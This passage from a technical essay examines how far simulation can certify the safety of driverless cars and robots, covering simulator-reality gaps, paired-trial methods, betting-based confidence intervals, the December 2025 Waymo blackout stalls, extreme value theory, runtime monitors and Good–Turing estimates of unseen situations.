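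In driving, Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, to generate both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, edit the road layout with a separate control, or replay a recorded drive along a different route. They can also create scenes that the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. Waymo presents this as a more rigorous safety benchmark, but its announcement does not compare simulated rankings or failure rates with those from real trials. Waymo could make that comparison for ordinary drives using its own logs, but it has no recorded drive to compare with the elephant scene, and the videos from which the model learned about elephants contain no lidar.

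## Whether the simulator matches the real world

A developer who has counted every failure in the full simulator knows only how often the system fails in simulation. That failure rate applies to the road if conditions occur as often there as in the simulator and lead to the same outcomes.

### Wrong frequencies and wrong outcomes

In the colder city, ice makes up 1% of hard-braking events. The controller from the three-class example crashes in one of every 100 icy events there, and its true rate is about 102 crashes per million events. The simulator may contain too little ice. The simulated tyres may also grip ice too well, so that the car crashes in only one of every 1,000 icy events. The table gives the simulated crashes per million events for each combination.

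| Crashes on ice in the simulator | Ice in 0.1% of events | Ice in 1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9 | 11.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 11.9 | 101.9 |

Either error alone hides 88% of the crashes, and the two together hide 97%.

Errors can also cancel out. In the milder city, where ice makes up 0.1% of events, the true rate is 11.9. A simulator with ten times too much ice and a tenth of the true crash rate on ice also gives 11.9. If the developer then corrects only the weather, the simulated rate falls to 2.9, which is less accurate. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence, and comparing the results class by class is safer.

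Frequencies are easier to check than outcomes because nobody has to run the automated system. Weather records and logs from ordinary cars can be used to estimate how often drivers brake hard on ice. If this accounts for 0.1% of braking events, about 100,000 logged events would be enough to estimate that share to within 10% of its value. A developer who kept separate simulated results for each class can then correct the class frequencies and recompute the weighted sum without running new simulations.

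The profile can change after the developer has measured it, though. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, and ask how assessors of driverless cars should handle a profile that keeps changing. The controller can also alter its own profile. If a cautious car leaves large gaps, other drivers may cut into them more often than they would in front of a human driver, and this won't appear in logs of human driving.

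### Comparing failure rates

To check outcomes, somebody has to run the automated system in reality and compare. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the failure rates themselves. A simulator has what they call risk estimation fidelity if the simulated and real estimates differ by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$, with confidence of at least $1-\alpha$. Let $\theta_s$ and $\theta_r$ be the true failure probabilities in the simulator and in reality, and let hats mark the estimates. The difference between the estimates then has three parts:

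$$\hat\theta_s - \hat\theta_r = (\hat\theta_s - \theta_s) + (\theta_s - \theta_r) + (\theta_r - \hat\theta_r)$$

The first part is the sampling error of the simulated runs, the middle part is the simulator's bias, and the last part is the sampling error of the real trials. Adding more simulated runs does not change the bias.

In an invented example, a failure is a near miss. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The two rates must be within 2 percentage points of each other, at 95% confidence. The observed difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of about 0.88 points. If the true difference is normally distributed around the observed one, the probability that it is within 2 points is 83%, below the required 95%, so the simulator fails the check.

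Adding simulated runs hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real scenarios. If the simulated rate stayed at 2.25%, an unlimited number of runs would raise the confidence only from 83% to 85%. When Zhao and colleagues double the simulated runs, the confidence rises to 91%, but mainly because they assume that the simulated rate rises to 2.55%. The simulator passes only after the developer improves it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs.

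A final batch of 50,000 runs puts the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%, but the real scenarios alone are compatible with rates from 1.8% to 5.0%. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also far too coarse for rare failures, since it is 20,000 times as large as a failure probability of one in a million. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more in practice.

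The procedure is also weaker if the developer keeps adjusting the simulator until it matches the same 500 scenarios. The match then partly reflects the adjustments, just as a passing set of 59 reactor runs means less if the operator has tried 14 sets. A fair check would need new real scenarios after each adjustment.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a small real sample can "certify" a simulator that is wrong in a similar way to the sample. When failures are rare, such a sample usually contains none. A controller that crashes in 12 of a million events has a 99.4% chance of getting through 500 real events without a crash. A simulator with no ice will very probably show no crash in 2,000 runs either. Both estimated crash rates are then zero, so they agree even though the simulator lacks ice, which causes most of the crashes.

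A failed check is good evidence that something is wrong with either the simulator or the real sample, but a passed check doesn't establish that the simulator is faithful. To establish that, Zhao and colleagues would add evidence about the quality of the physical models and the software development, though they leave the method for combining it with the statistics to future work. They also point out that similar failure rates can come from very different failures. For example, the real car might have its near misses at junctions and the simulated car on slip roads.

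### The limit on paired trials

A paired trial avoids this confusion by running one situation both in the simulator and in reality. The dangerous result is a real failure that the simulator misses. Let $R$ be a failure in reality and $S$ a failure in the simulator. Every real failure either also occurs in the simulator or doesn't, so

$$P(R) = P(R \text{ and } S) + P(R \text{ and not } S) \le P(S) + P(R \text{ and not } S).$$

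The real failure probability is at most the simulated failure probability plus the probability that the system fails in the real world but not in simulation. More simulated runs can reduce the uncertainty about the first term but not about the second.

Suppose the developer has 3 million simulated runs without a failure and 500 paired trials in which the simulator missed nothing. The first term is below one in a million. By the rule of three, the second is below 3/500, or 0.6%. The certificate for the real car is therefore about 0.6%, some 6,000 times weaker than the simulated result. (It also holds with only 90% confidence, because either bound may be wrong. Keeping 95% for the sum raises the limit to about 0.74%.)

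If the simulated car also passed all 500 paired trials, the real car must have passed them too. Those 500 real passes give the 0.6% figure without any simulator. To bring the second term down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million pairs, which would include enough real trials to certify the car directly.

A better analysis of the same outcomes can't remove this limit. Suppose one simulator is perfect and another misses a real failure in one of every 1,000 situations. The second simulator has a 61% chance of showing no misses in 500 paired trials. Any method that uses only the outcomes and certifies the first simulator to a one-in-a-million standard would therefore usually certify the second too.

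A developer can do better by adding information about where the simulator is likely to be wrong. If all 500 pairs are on ice and the simulator misses nothing, it misses real failures in at most 0.6% of icy events. If ice makes up 0.1% of all events, that is at most 6 missed failures on ice per million events, a thousandth of the earlier limit. But dry roads, which make up 90% of events, then have no pairs, and limiting missed failures there to one per million events of all kinds would take 2.7 million pairs. Most engineers would trust the simulator on dry roads anyway because they know how tyres and brakes work, which is a different kind of evidence from the pairs.

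Comparing margins instead of passes and failures may also support a stronger claim, but the result depends on the shape of the error curve's tail, as with the needed gap earlier. Suppose the difference between the simulated and real gaps has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre over the 500 pairs. If it follows a normal curve, the simulator overstates the gap by more than 5 metres in about 0.3 events per million, so a simulated margin of 5 metres would be very safe. Under the same heavier-tailed curve as before, the rate is about 670 per million, and 500 pairs would still contain no overstatement that large about 72% of the time.

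Operators of large driverless fleets may be able to collect millions of pairs of real and simulated results by replaying recorded drives in a simulator. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this log-replay simulation as increasingly common. It ranges from scoring the software's choices on a fixed recording to rebuilding the sensor data and letting the other road users react. However, the real result in each pair comes from the software version that drove the car. A developer can replay the same drives with a later version, but nobody knows what that version would have done on the road.

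### The same system in simulation and reality

Few studies of individual systems have nearly that many pairs. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022) compared a small-scale self-driving car with a digital copy of it, giving the driving software abnormal and deliberately misleading inputs in both settings. Although the copy was faithful, only some failures carried over from one setting to the other. They concluded that this gap threatens testing methods that use only virtual cars. They also identified kinds of test in which the simulated result predicts the physical one well enough that the physical test is unnecessary.

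In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did a similar comparison with a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and created a 3D model of each from a single picture. They matched the simulated cameras, table and background to the real laboratory. They scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success).

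The first policy had learned only to move a tomato. Across the different objects, its simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The second policy, π0, was a general-purpose one fine-tuned on seven objects. Its correlation was 0.59 with four starting positions for the object, but about −0.05 when one of the four was left out.

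The excluded position was the hardest, both in reality and in simulation. The simulator evidently reproduced the difference between this position and the three easy ones, but it did not usefully predict which objects the robot would mishandle in the easy positions. A developer who saw only the 0.59 could easily overestimate the simulator's accuracy.

Some disagreement comes from variation between trials rather than from the simulator. The same real trial can end differently when repeated, because the policy may involve chance and a slight shift in the object's position can change the outcome. Badithela and colleagues reduced this noise by using the same random seeds in both settings and averaging 20 simulated attempts with the object placed within a 2-centimetre square around its real position. This raises the correlation between simulated and real results but does not make individual failures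 predictable.

They also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. This is acceptable here because they then used real trials to correct the simulated scores. It would be indefensible in a simulation-only certificate, because it selects the simulator that makes the system look best.

### Combining simulated and real trials

A developer without real trials can only assume how large the gap is between the simulator and the real world. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives performance bounds from a finite number of simulator runs, assuming the simulator exactly represents the real dynamics. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a version that allows for a gap of an assumed size. If simulation bounds the failure probability at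 one in a million and the assumed gap is two in a million, the certified bound is three in a million. If the real gap is 100 in a million, that bound can be false, and no number of simulator runs will reveal the error.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap measure the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Despite the title, they don't measure the difference between the simulator and the real world. They run both the model and the simulator from a dense grid of states, average many simulator runs at each state, and fit a function that bounds the difference. They rely on Lipschitz constants estimated from data to extend the bound between grid points. They then design a controller that tolerates errors up to the bound.

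Sangeerth and colleagues' new controller for a small wheeled robot had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs. A controller from an earlier method that ignored randomness in the simulator hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000. The formal guarantee, at about 96%, covers only the average path. Sangeerth and colleagues use no real data and assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, so their result belongs with the checks on surrogate models. They leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

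#### Correcting the simulator with pairs

SureSim, a method from Badithela and colleagues, takes the average score from a large number of simulated trials, then adds the average difference between real and simulated scores in a small number of situations run both in reality and in simulation. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated situations. In 60 further situations run both ways, it succeeds 45 times in simulation (75%) and 42 times in reality (70%). The correction is −5 points, so the estimated real-world success rate is 75%.

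This estimate is right on average no matter how bad the simulator is, because the pairs are used to measure the simulator's bias. The estimate is more precise when simulated and real results rise and fall together, because their difference then varies little and a few pairs are enough to estimate it. If the results are unrelated, the difference varies more than the real results alone, and the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

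With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulations, SureSim reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval for the tomato policy from 0.187 to 0.16. It needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed to reach the same width. For π0, the saving was over 20% with four starting positions, but there was no saving with three positions, where simulated and real results were uncorrelated. Adding simulations eventually stops helping because it doesn't remove the uncertainty in the correction for the difference between simulated and real results.

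The guarantee holds only if the developer draws all situations from the distribution that matters and picks the pairs from them at random. The experiment met this condition only approximately. The extra simulations used objects from a digital library because no collection of thousands of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The correction came from toy kitchen items, so it is not guaranteed to be right for the library's objects.

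Luo and colleagues use pairs in a similar way, in a method known as control variates. They multiply the simulated results by a factor that depends on how well they predict the real ones, so an uninformative simulator gets little weight. With $n$ pairs, $k$ extra simulations and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

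where $F$ is the real result. With unlimited simulation and a correlation of 0.9, the developer needs only 19% as many real trials. At 0.5, the figure is 75%. To raise the correlation, Luo and colleagues train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scenario. The pairs used for training can't be used again for the estimate.

That greatly reduces the real testing needed to estimate an average, such as the typical time to a collision, but rare failures still require a great deal of it. Even with a correlation of 0.9, measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 19 million real trials, down from 100 million. Luo and colleagues say that measures of rare, extreme results are critical for validation but not the focus of their work.

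Their confidence interval is also less reliable in small samples because it uses a variance estimated from the same data. This is most obvious when no real trial fails, because the estimated failure probability and variance are then both zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which would mean that the system never fails. Badithela and colleagues tested the method using one simulator setting in place of reality, and their results suggest that its intervals can contain the true value less often as simulations are added. SureSim avoids this problem by using intervals that are valid for any number of trials. By the formula of Luo and colleagues, 30 pairs would have been as good as 60 real trials for the tomato policy. SureSim saves fewer trials partly because its intervals must also be valid in small samples.

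*X4Val* (2026) extends the idea to unpaired data. A neural network learns to predict real results from whatever related data the developer has, including data from other settings. The samples in the final estimate must still come from the conditions the system will operate in. According to Chen and Weng, the method needs a prediction for every real trial, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *X4Val* also leaves measures of tail risk to future work.

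#### Betting on real trials

Chen and Weng use simulators in a way that can't invalidate the result. To test the claim that a robot fails in a share $\mu$ of trials, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim before each real trial. Let $y$ be 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't. A stake of $\lambda$ multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$1 + \lambda(y - \mu).$$

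If the claim is true, then the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rejects every value of $\mu$ for which the gambler reaches 20, and the remaining values form the confidence interval. For example, if the claim is that the robot fails 10% of the time, the largest allowed bet on success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.11 after each trial without a failure. After 29 such trials in a row, the gambler has 21 units, so the method rejects the claim.

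The simulators only help to choose the stakes. The developer supplies a bank of them, each with its own predicted average and variance, and those that have predicted the real results well get more weight in choosing the next bet. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, which rule out fewer values of $\mu$ and make the interval wider. But the bets are still fair when the claim being tested is true, so the interval remains valid. The developer can also look at the results after every trial and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

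The upper limit from this guarantee can fall only as low as the one from the paired trials. If all $n$ real trials are clean, the largest possible bets give a wealth of $(1-\mu)^{-n}$. This reaches 20 when $(1-\mu)^n$ falls to 0.05, which is the condition behind the rule of three. After 500 clean trials, even a perfect simulator can't bring the upper limit below 0.6%.

The method therefore helps when the results vary. Chen and Weng tested it on artificial data, a humanoid robot following joystick commands, a wheeled robot with an arm, and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum. On average, their intervals were 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. The reduction was 32.26% with at most 30 real trials and about 10% with at most 10. With a deliberately biased bank, the intervals were still 22.9% narrower, but the spread was 60 points, so the method sometimes did worse than the alternatives.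 The averages leave out SureSim, which Chen and Weng could apply only to the humanoid.

It is unclear how much simulation contributes to the narrower intervals. For the wheeled and four-legged robots, Chen and Weng had recordings of earlier tests but no matching simulator, so they filled the bank with artificial probability distributions that contributed only a mean and a variance. The intervals still narrowed. For the humanoid, three variants of a physics simulator performed about as well as much larger artificial banks and improved the interval faster at the start. A simulator of the actual robot seems to help most when there are very few real trials.

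#### Testing a new controller on old records

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) consider an operator who already uses a safe controller and wants to replace it with one trained in simulation. Their method, Dejavu, tests the new controller on records of the old one before the new one acts.

The method weights the records, as in importance sampling. Suppose a delivery robot's old controller passes close to an obstacle in 10% of trips, and 5% of those close passes end in contact. If the new controller would pass close in 20% of trips, each record with a close pass counts double, and the predicted contact rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. If a trip involves several decisions, the method multiplies their weights. A betting procedure then uses the weighted records to calculate an upper limit on the contact rate, and the operator deploys the new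 controller only if this limit is below the permitted rate.

Each deployment carries some risk of a mistake, and if that risk stayed constant, a long series of updates would eventually go wrong. Tangri and Calliess therefore fix the total risk for the system's lifetime, 7.5% in their experiments, and divide it among successive updates in shares of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on. Another 2.5% covers the possibility that the first controller was unsafe. The chance that the operator ever deploys an unsafe controller is then at most 10%.

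This guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's quality. A poor simulator produces controllers that are unsafe or only just safe, which fail the test or need more records to pass it. The guarantee requires that costs and weights have known upper limits, the new controller learned nothing from the records used to test it, trips are independent, and conditions stay fixed. The old controller must also have some chance of choosing every action the new one might take. If the old controller never passes close to an obstacle, its records contain no information about close passes.

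"Safe" here means that the average cost stays below a limit, which can be a much weaker requirement than a low crash rate. In one experiment, a running robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 3.21 m/s. For a limit of one failure per million trips and a 5% risk of error, the data formula requires at least 6 million trips with the old controller. Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, and it stayed within the promised risk while earning more reward than the other safe methods. But the "production" environments were also simulated, so these tests check the mathematics and provide little evidence about real robots.

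The methods differ most in what happens when the simulator is wrong:

| Method | Real data | Effect of a bad simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues | None | The certificate can be false |
| Sangeerth and colleagues | None | The certificate can be false for the real system |
| Luo and colleagues | Paired trials | Little or no saving; small samples are unreliable in any case |
| *X4Val* | Trials from actual operating conditions | Little or no saving; guarantee only for large samples |
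| SureSim | Paired trials | Wider interval, still valid |
| Chen and Weng | Unpaired trials | Wider interval, still valid |
| Dejavu | Records of a safe controller | More records needed, still valid |

Guarantees that hold no matter how accurate the simulator is get their validity from real data. Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed, sometimes considerably, but it can't replace them.

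### Is a simulator as hard to validate as the policy?

If only real trials of the finished system count as evidence, simulation alone can never certify that a failure is rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reached much the same conclusion when they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and supported it with an example.

Suppose extensive real-world driving has shown that the simulator predicts one policy's accident probability to within one in a billion. The developer then switches to a new policy that, in one of every 100 million cases, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator could omit this reaction and still have been extremely accurate for the old policy, which never provoked it. The developer therefore has to test the new policy on real roads to find out whether the simulator is right about it.

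The argument is correct when the developer compares only the simulator's final results with reality, but engineers can also check its physics part by part. They can measure braking on ice with any driver, or none, and the result applies to every controller that later uses the same brakes and tyres. Such measurements need far fewer trials because every stop provides useful data, whereas a million braking events may include only a few crashes. If deceleration varies by 0.3 m/s² between stops, 30 stops establish the average to within about 0.1 m/s². In the car-following example, an error of that size changes the final gap by about half a metre when the car brakes at 6 m/s², and by 1.25 metres at 4 m/s².

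Separate checks also avoid the need to test every combination of conditions. Ten tyre conditions, ten road surfaces and ten vehicle weights make 1,000 combinations but only 30 individual settings. Testing only the individual settings depends on knowing how the parts interact. Brakes that perform well in cold tests may fade on a long descent with a heavy load, and a developer who tested temperature and weight separately could miss this. Some tests of the complete vehicle are still necessary to check the theory of how the parts interact, but this takes far fewer than 3 million tests.

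This reply doesn't work for Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example, because the behaviour of confused human drivers isn't a matter of physics. Nobody can measure how people respond to a manoeuvre that no car has yet made. Recordings of earlier traffic contain only responses to earlier driving policies. The laws of motion can be used to extend a braking test to a new speed, but no known law can be used to extend those recorded responses to a new policy.

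Camera images fall in between. Engineers can measure lenses and lighting separately, but one neural network may react to a difference between real and simulated images that no person would notice, while another may ignore it. Badithela and colleagues point out that the gap between simulation and reality can change with the policy under test, even when the robot and the simulator stay the same. A simulator that was accurate for one network must therefore be checked again for the next.

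How well component tests support the simulation of the following car depends on what its controller receives as input. If the controller receives only the distance and speed of the car ahead, from sensors with well-measured errors, tests of brakes, tyres and sensors support most of the simulation and remain useful when the developer updates the controller. If it receives camera images, each update could change whether the network responds to simulated images as it does to real ones. In both cases, the tests cover only the components and conditions that somebody thought to include.

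## Dangerous states the simulation does not contain

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at intersections, and the company suspended its service until the next day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote employee to confirm its choice before it proceeds. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of them blocked the road while they waited. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

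More details came out at a city hearing in March 2026. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and stopped 1,593 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each stop lasted at least two minutes. The cars coped well early in the blackout, but Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants fell behind in the evening. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. It also says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

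Cars that can handle one dark traffic light can fail at hundreds because their requests for checks queue up. Suppose that each check takes an assistant 2 minutes (an invented figure), so 70 assistants can complete 35 a minute. If each of 800 cars drives for 40 minutes between checks, they send about 19 requests a minute and rarely have to wait. If the outage spreads and each car drives for only 10 minutes between checks, the assistants would have to complete 67 checks a minute to answer promptly. They can complete only 35, so the average stop grows to about 13 minutes, and about 450 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment. A developer who simulated one car at a time would see a two-minute stop in both cases.

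On Waymo's account, then, its cars and staff could handle each element alone, but not the combination at that scale. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS connects this to treating each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. The 3/n rule also treats the cars as independent, since it assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next.

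Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The next large jam had a different cause. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in traffic after a fireworks display. Some of the cars ran out of power and needed towing.

### How a state can be missing

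Some dangerous states are in the simulator but rarely come up, such as ice at 0.1% of braking events. A developer can deal with these through more runs or importance sampling. Other states are known, but nobody has modelled them, perhaps because they are difficult to simulate or are another department's responsibility. The San Francisco blackout seems to be one of these. Engineers knew that traffic lights fail together and that queues form when requests outnumber staff, so they could have simulated it without discovering anything new. The number of candidates makes such states hard to cover, since 100 known adverse conditions yield 4,950 pairs and 161,700 combinations of three.

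Finally, there are states that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, has separate requirements for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. For the unknown ones, it recommends exploring real roads and testing with a fleet over a long period. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce this road testing. They found that several have potential, but all have substantial shortcomings and none can fully replace road testing.

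Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, objects to a common definition of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. The definition refers to "a given operating environment", but real environments change and nobody can define them completely. Developers can respond in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption about what is missing.

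### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often events more extreme than any in the data will happen. Traffic researchers use it to estimate crash rates from near misses, and other researchers have used it to forecast rare behaviour in language models. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that the number of near misses alone doesn't show how likely a crash is.

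A common measure of danger is the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) reverses its sign, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash has a value of zero or more. For a high enough threshold $u$, the values beyond it approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

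$$\Pr(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ determines how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer to a crash. The shape $\xi$ determines how the tail ends. If $\xi$ is positive, extreme values are relatively common. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ is negative, the values have an upper limit, beyond which the formula gives zero.

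Suppose a fleet records 80,000 hard-braking events, and in 400 of them the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. A crash is then 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold. With a fitted scale of 0.25 seconds, the estimated crash rate depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape $\xi$ | Share of near misses that become crashes | Crashes per million events |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
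| 0 | 0.25% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.91% | 45 |

If the best estimate of the shape parameter is zero, 400 near misses determine it only to within about 0.1 at 95% confidence. The estimated crash rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 45 per million, or from about 2 to 30 if the developer refits the scale parameter for each shape. The estimate is still useful, because measuring a rate of 12 per million to within 10% by counting crashes would take about 8 million events.

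Some evidence suggests that the method works on ordinary roads. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied it to a 250,000 km field test, and the results matched crash statistics for rear-end collisions reasonably well. In another comparison, Åsljung and colleagues found that estimates were more robust when they measured closeness to the point where a collision becomes inevitable, rather than closeness to the collision itself. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted a related model to data from Waymo's sensors, but checked it against observed near misses rather than crashes. The fit was mixed, and the model predicted too few near misses at the milder thresholds.

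The extrapolation assumes that crashes arise by the same mechanism as near misses, only more severely. That is plausible for a driver who brakes a little too late, but not for a neural network that completely fails to recognise an unusual trailer. Suppose this failure occurs in 10 of every million events and always causes a crash, with no increasingly close calls beforehand. A record of 80,000 events has a 45% chance of containing none of these crashes, and the estimate would then be 12 per million when the true rate is 22. Similarly, in the queueing example with 70 assistants, the average stop barely lengthens until requests approach the staff's capacity, so a forecast for a large outage based on waiting times from small ones would be misleading.

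### Allowing for a wrong profile

A developer can also accept that the simulated operational profile is wrong and calculate the worst failure probability over all distributions within a stated distance of it. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the simulated failure probability is $p$ and the distance is at most $\delta$, the real failure probability can't exceed $p + \delta$, provided that each condition leads to the same outcome in simulation and in reality. This bound covers states that the simulator lacks, but it quickly becomes too loose to be useful as $\delta$ grows. With $p$ at one in a million and $\delta$ at one in a thousand, the bound is about 1,000 times the simulated value. To certify a failure probability of at most two in a million with the same $p$, the developer would have to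 know that $\delta$ is at most one in a million.

Another distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is more sensitive to changes in rare events. If the divergence of the real profile from the simulated one is at most $\rho$, the worst failure probability $q$ is the larger solution of

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \rho.$$

The car that keeps a gap of 44 metres crashes once in a million events, and the gap it needs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The table shows how far the mean of that distribution would have to shift to produce each distance.

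| Distance $\rho$ | Equivalent shift of the mean gap | Worst case, crashes per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.6 cm | 2.7 |
| 0.0001 | 6 cm | 38 |
| 0.01 | 57 cm | 1,570 |

A thousand measured events would leave a standard error of about 13 cm in the mean, so the developer can't justify even the middle row. The bound is also very pessimistic, since an actual shift of 57 cm would only double the crash rate to 2 per million. The bound's other 1,568 crashes per million come from hypothetical distributions that move probability directly onto the crashes.

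The Kullback-Leibler bound is pessimistic, but it gives no protection against states missing from the simulator. If a state has zero probability in the simulator but occurs in reality, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence assumes there are no such states. Total variation allows for missing states, but then the whole result depends on $\delta$, the assumed limit on the distance, and simulated runs contain no information about how large $\delta$ should be.

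### Excluding the state and watching for it

A developer that can't simulate a state can prohibit the system from operating in it. For example, a delivery company might keep its vehicles off the road in snow. Because conditions can change during a trip, the vehicle also needs a monitor to detect the excluded state and a fallback, such as pulling over. Engineers have used this arrangement for decades. *Autonomy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Topics and Challenges* traces it to the Simplex architecture, described in a 1996 report, and presents a similar design for AI in which a simpler "checker" supervises a complex "doer".

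In the three-class example, ice causes 10 of the 11.9 crashes per million braking events. Suppose the developer excludes ice and adds a monitor that detects it 99% of the time and makes the car pull over. Of the 1,000 icy events in every million, the monitor misses 10, which lead to 0.1 crashes. It stops the car in the other 990, and if it raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 remaining events, it stops the car unnecessarily 999 times. If one stop in 1,000 causes a crash, the stops add 2 crashes. The total falls from 11.9 to about 4. If the monitor detected only half of the icy events, the total would be 8.4.

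The claim about the car therefore becomes a claim about the monitor, which needs its own evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. Its accuracy is 99.99%, but if only 20 of those decisions involved a real danger, it missed one danger in ten. Many logs record that an error occurred but not its type. The paper shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

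Checking the monitor's interventions is harder still. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To tell which, an assessor has to model how the car and other road users would have moved without the braking. Errors in that model can distort the monitor's score.

Developers can estimate how often a monitor detects ice by testing it on ice, but they cannot run such a test for a state nobody has thought of. A monitor can instead look for anything unfamiliar, but testers can measure its performance only on the unfamiliar examples they can supply. The monitor may also share a weakness with the system it supervises. If both use the same camera, glare that hides a trailer from one may hide it from the other.

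During the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's cars detected the unlit traffic lights and requested remote help. This fallback failed because the outage that triggered the requests also produced too many of them to handle. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that remote operations need a backup for catastrophic failures. A developer who multiplies a small chance of needing the fallback by a small chance that it fails assumes that the two are independent.

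### Estimating how much is still unseen

It is possible to estimate how often new kinds of situation will occur without knowing what they are. Alan Turing found a way to do this during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 encounters and sorts them into types, and 12 types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter belongs to a new type is

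$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.0012.$$

Exactly 12 of the 10,000 encounters in the log are of a type that appears only once. If encounters are independent and conditions don't change, the next encounter is about as likely to be of a type missing from the log as a randomly chosen logged encounter is to be of a type missing from the other 9,999. That probability is about 12 in 10,000. The estimate is rough, since another log of the same size could easily contain 7 or 18 types that appear only once.

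The estimate depends on how the analyst defines a type. If every dark traffic light counts as the same type, a citywide blackout adds thousands of familiar encounters but no new types. If the analyst distinguishes trucks by colour, far more types will occur only once. The encounters must also come from real operation. If they come from simulated runs, the formula estimates how often the simulator will produce something new and gives no information about what the simulator can't produce.

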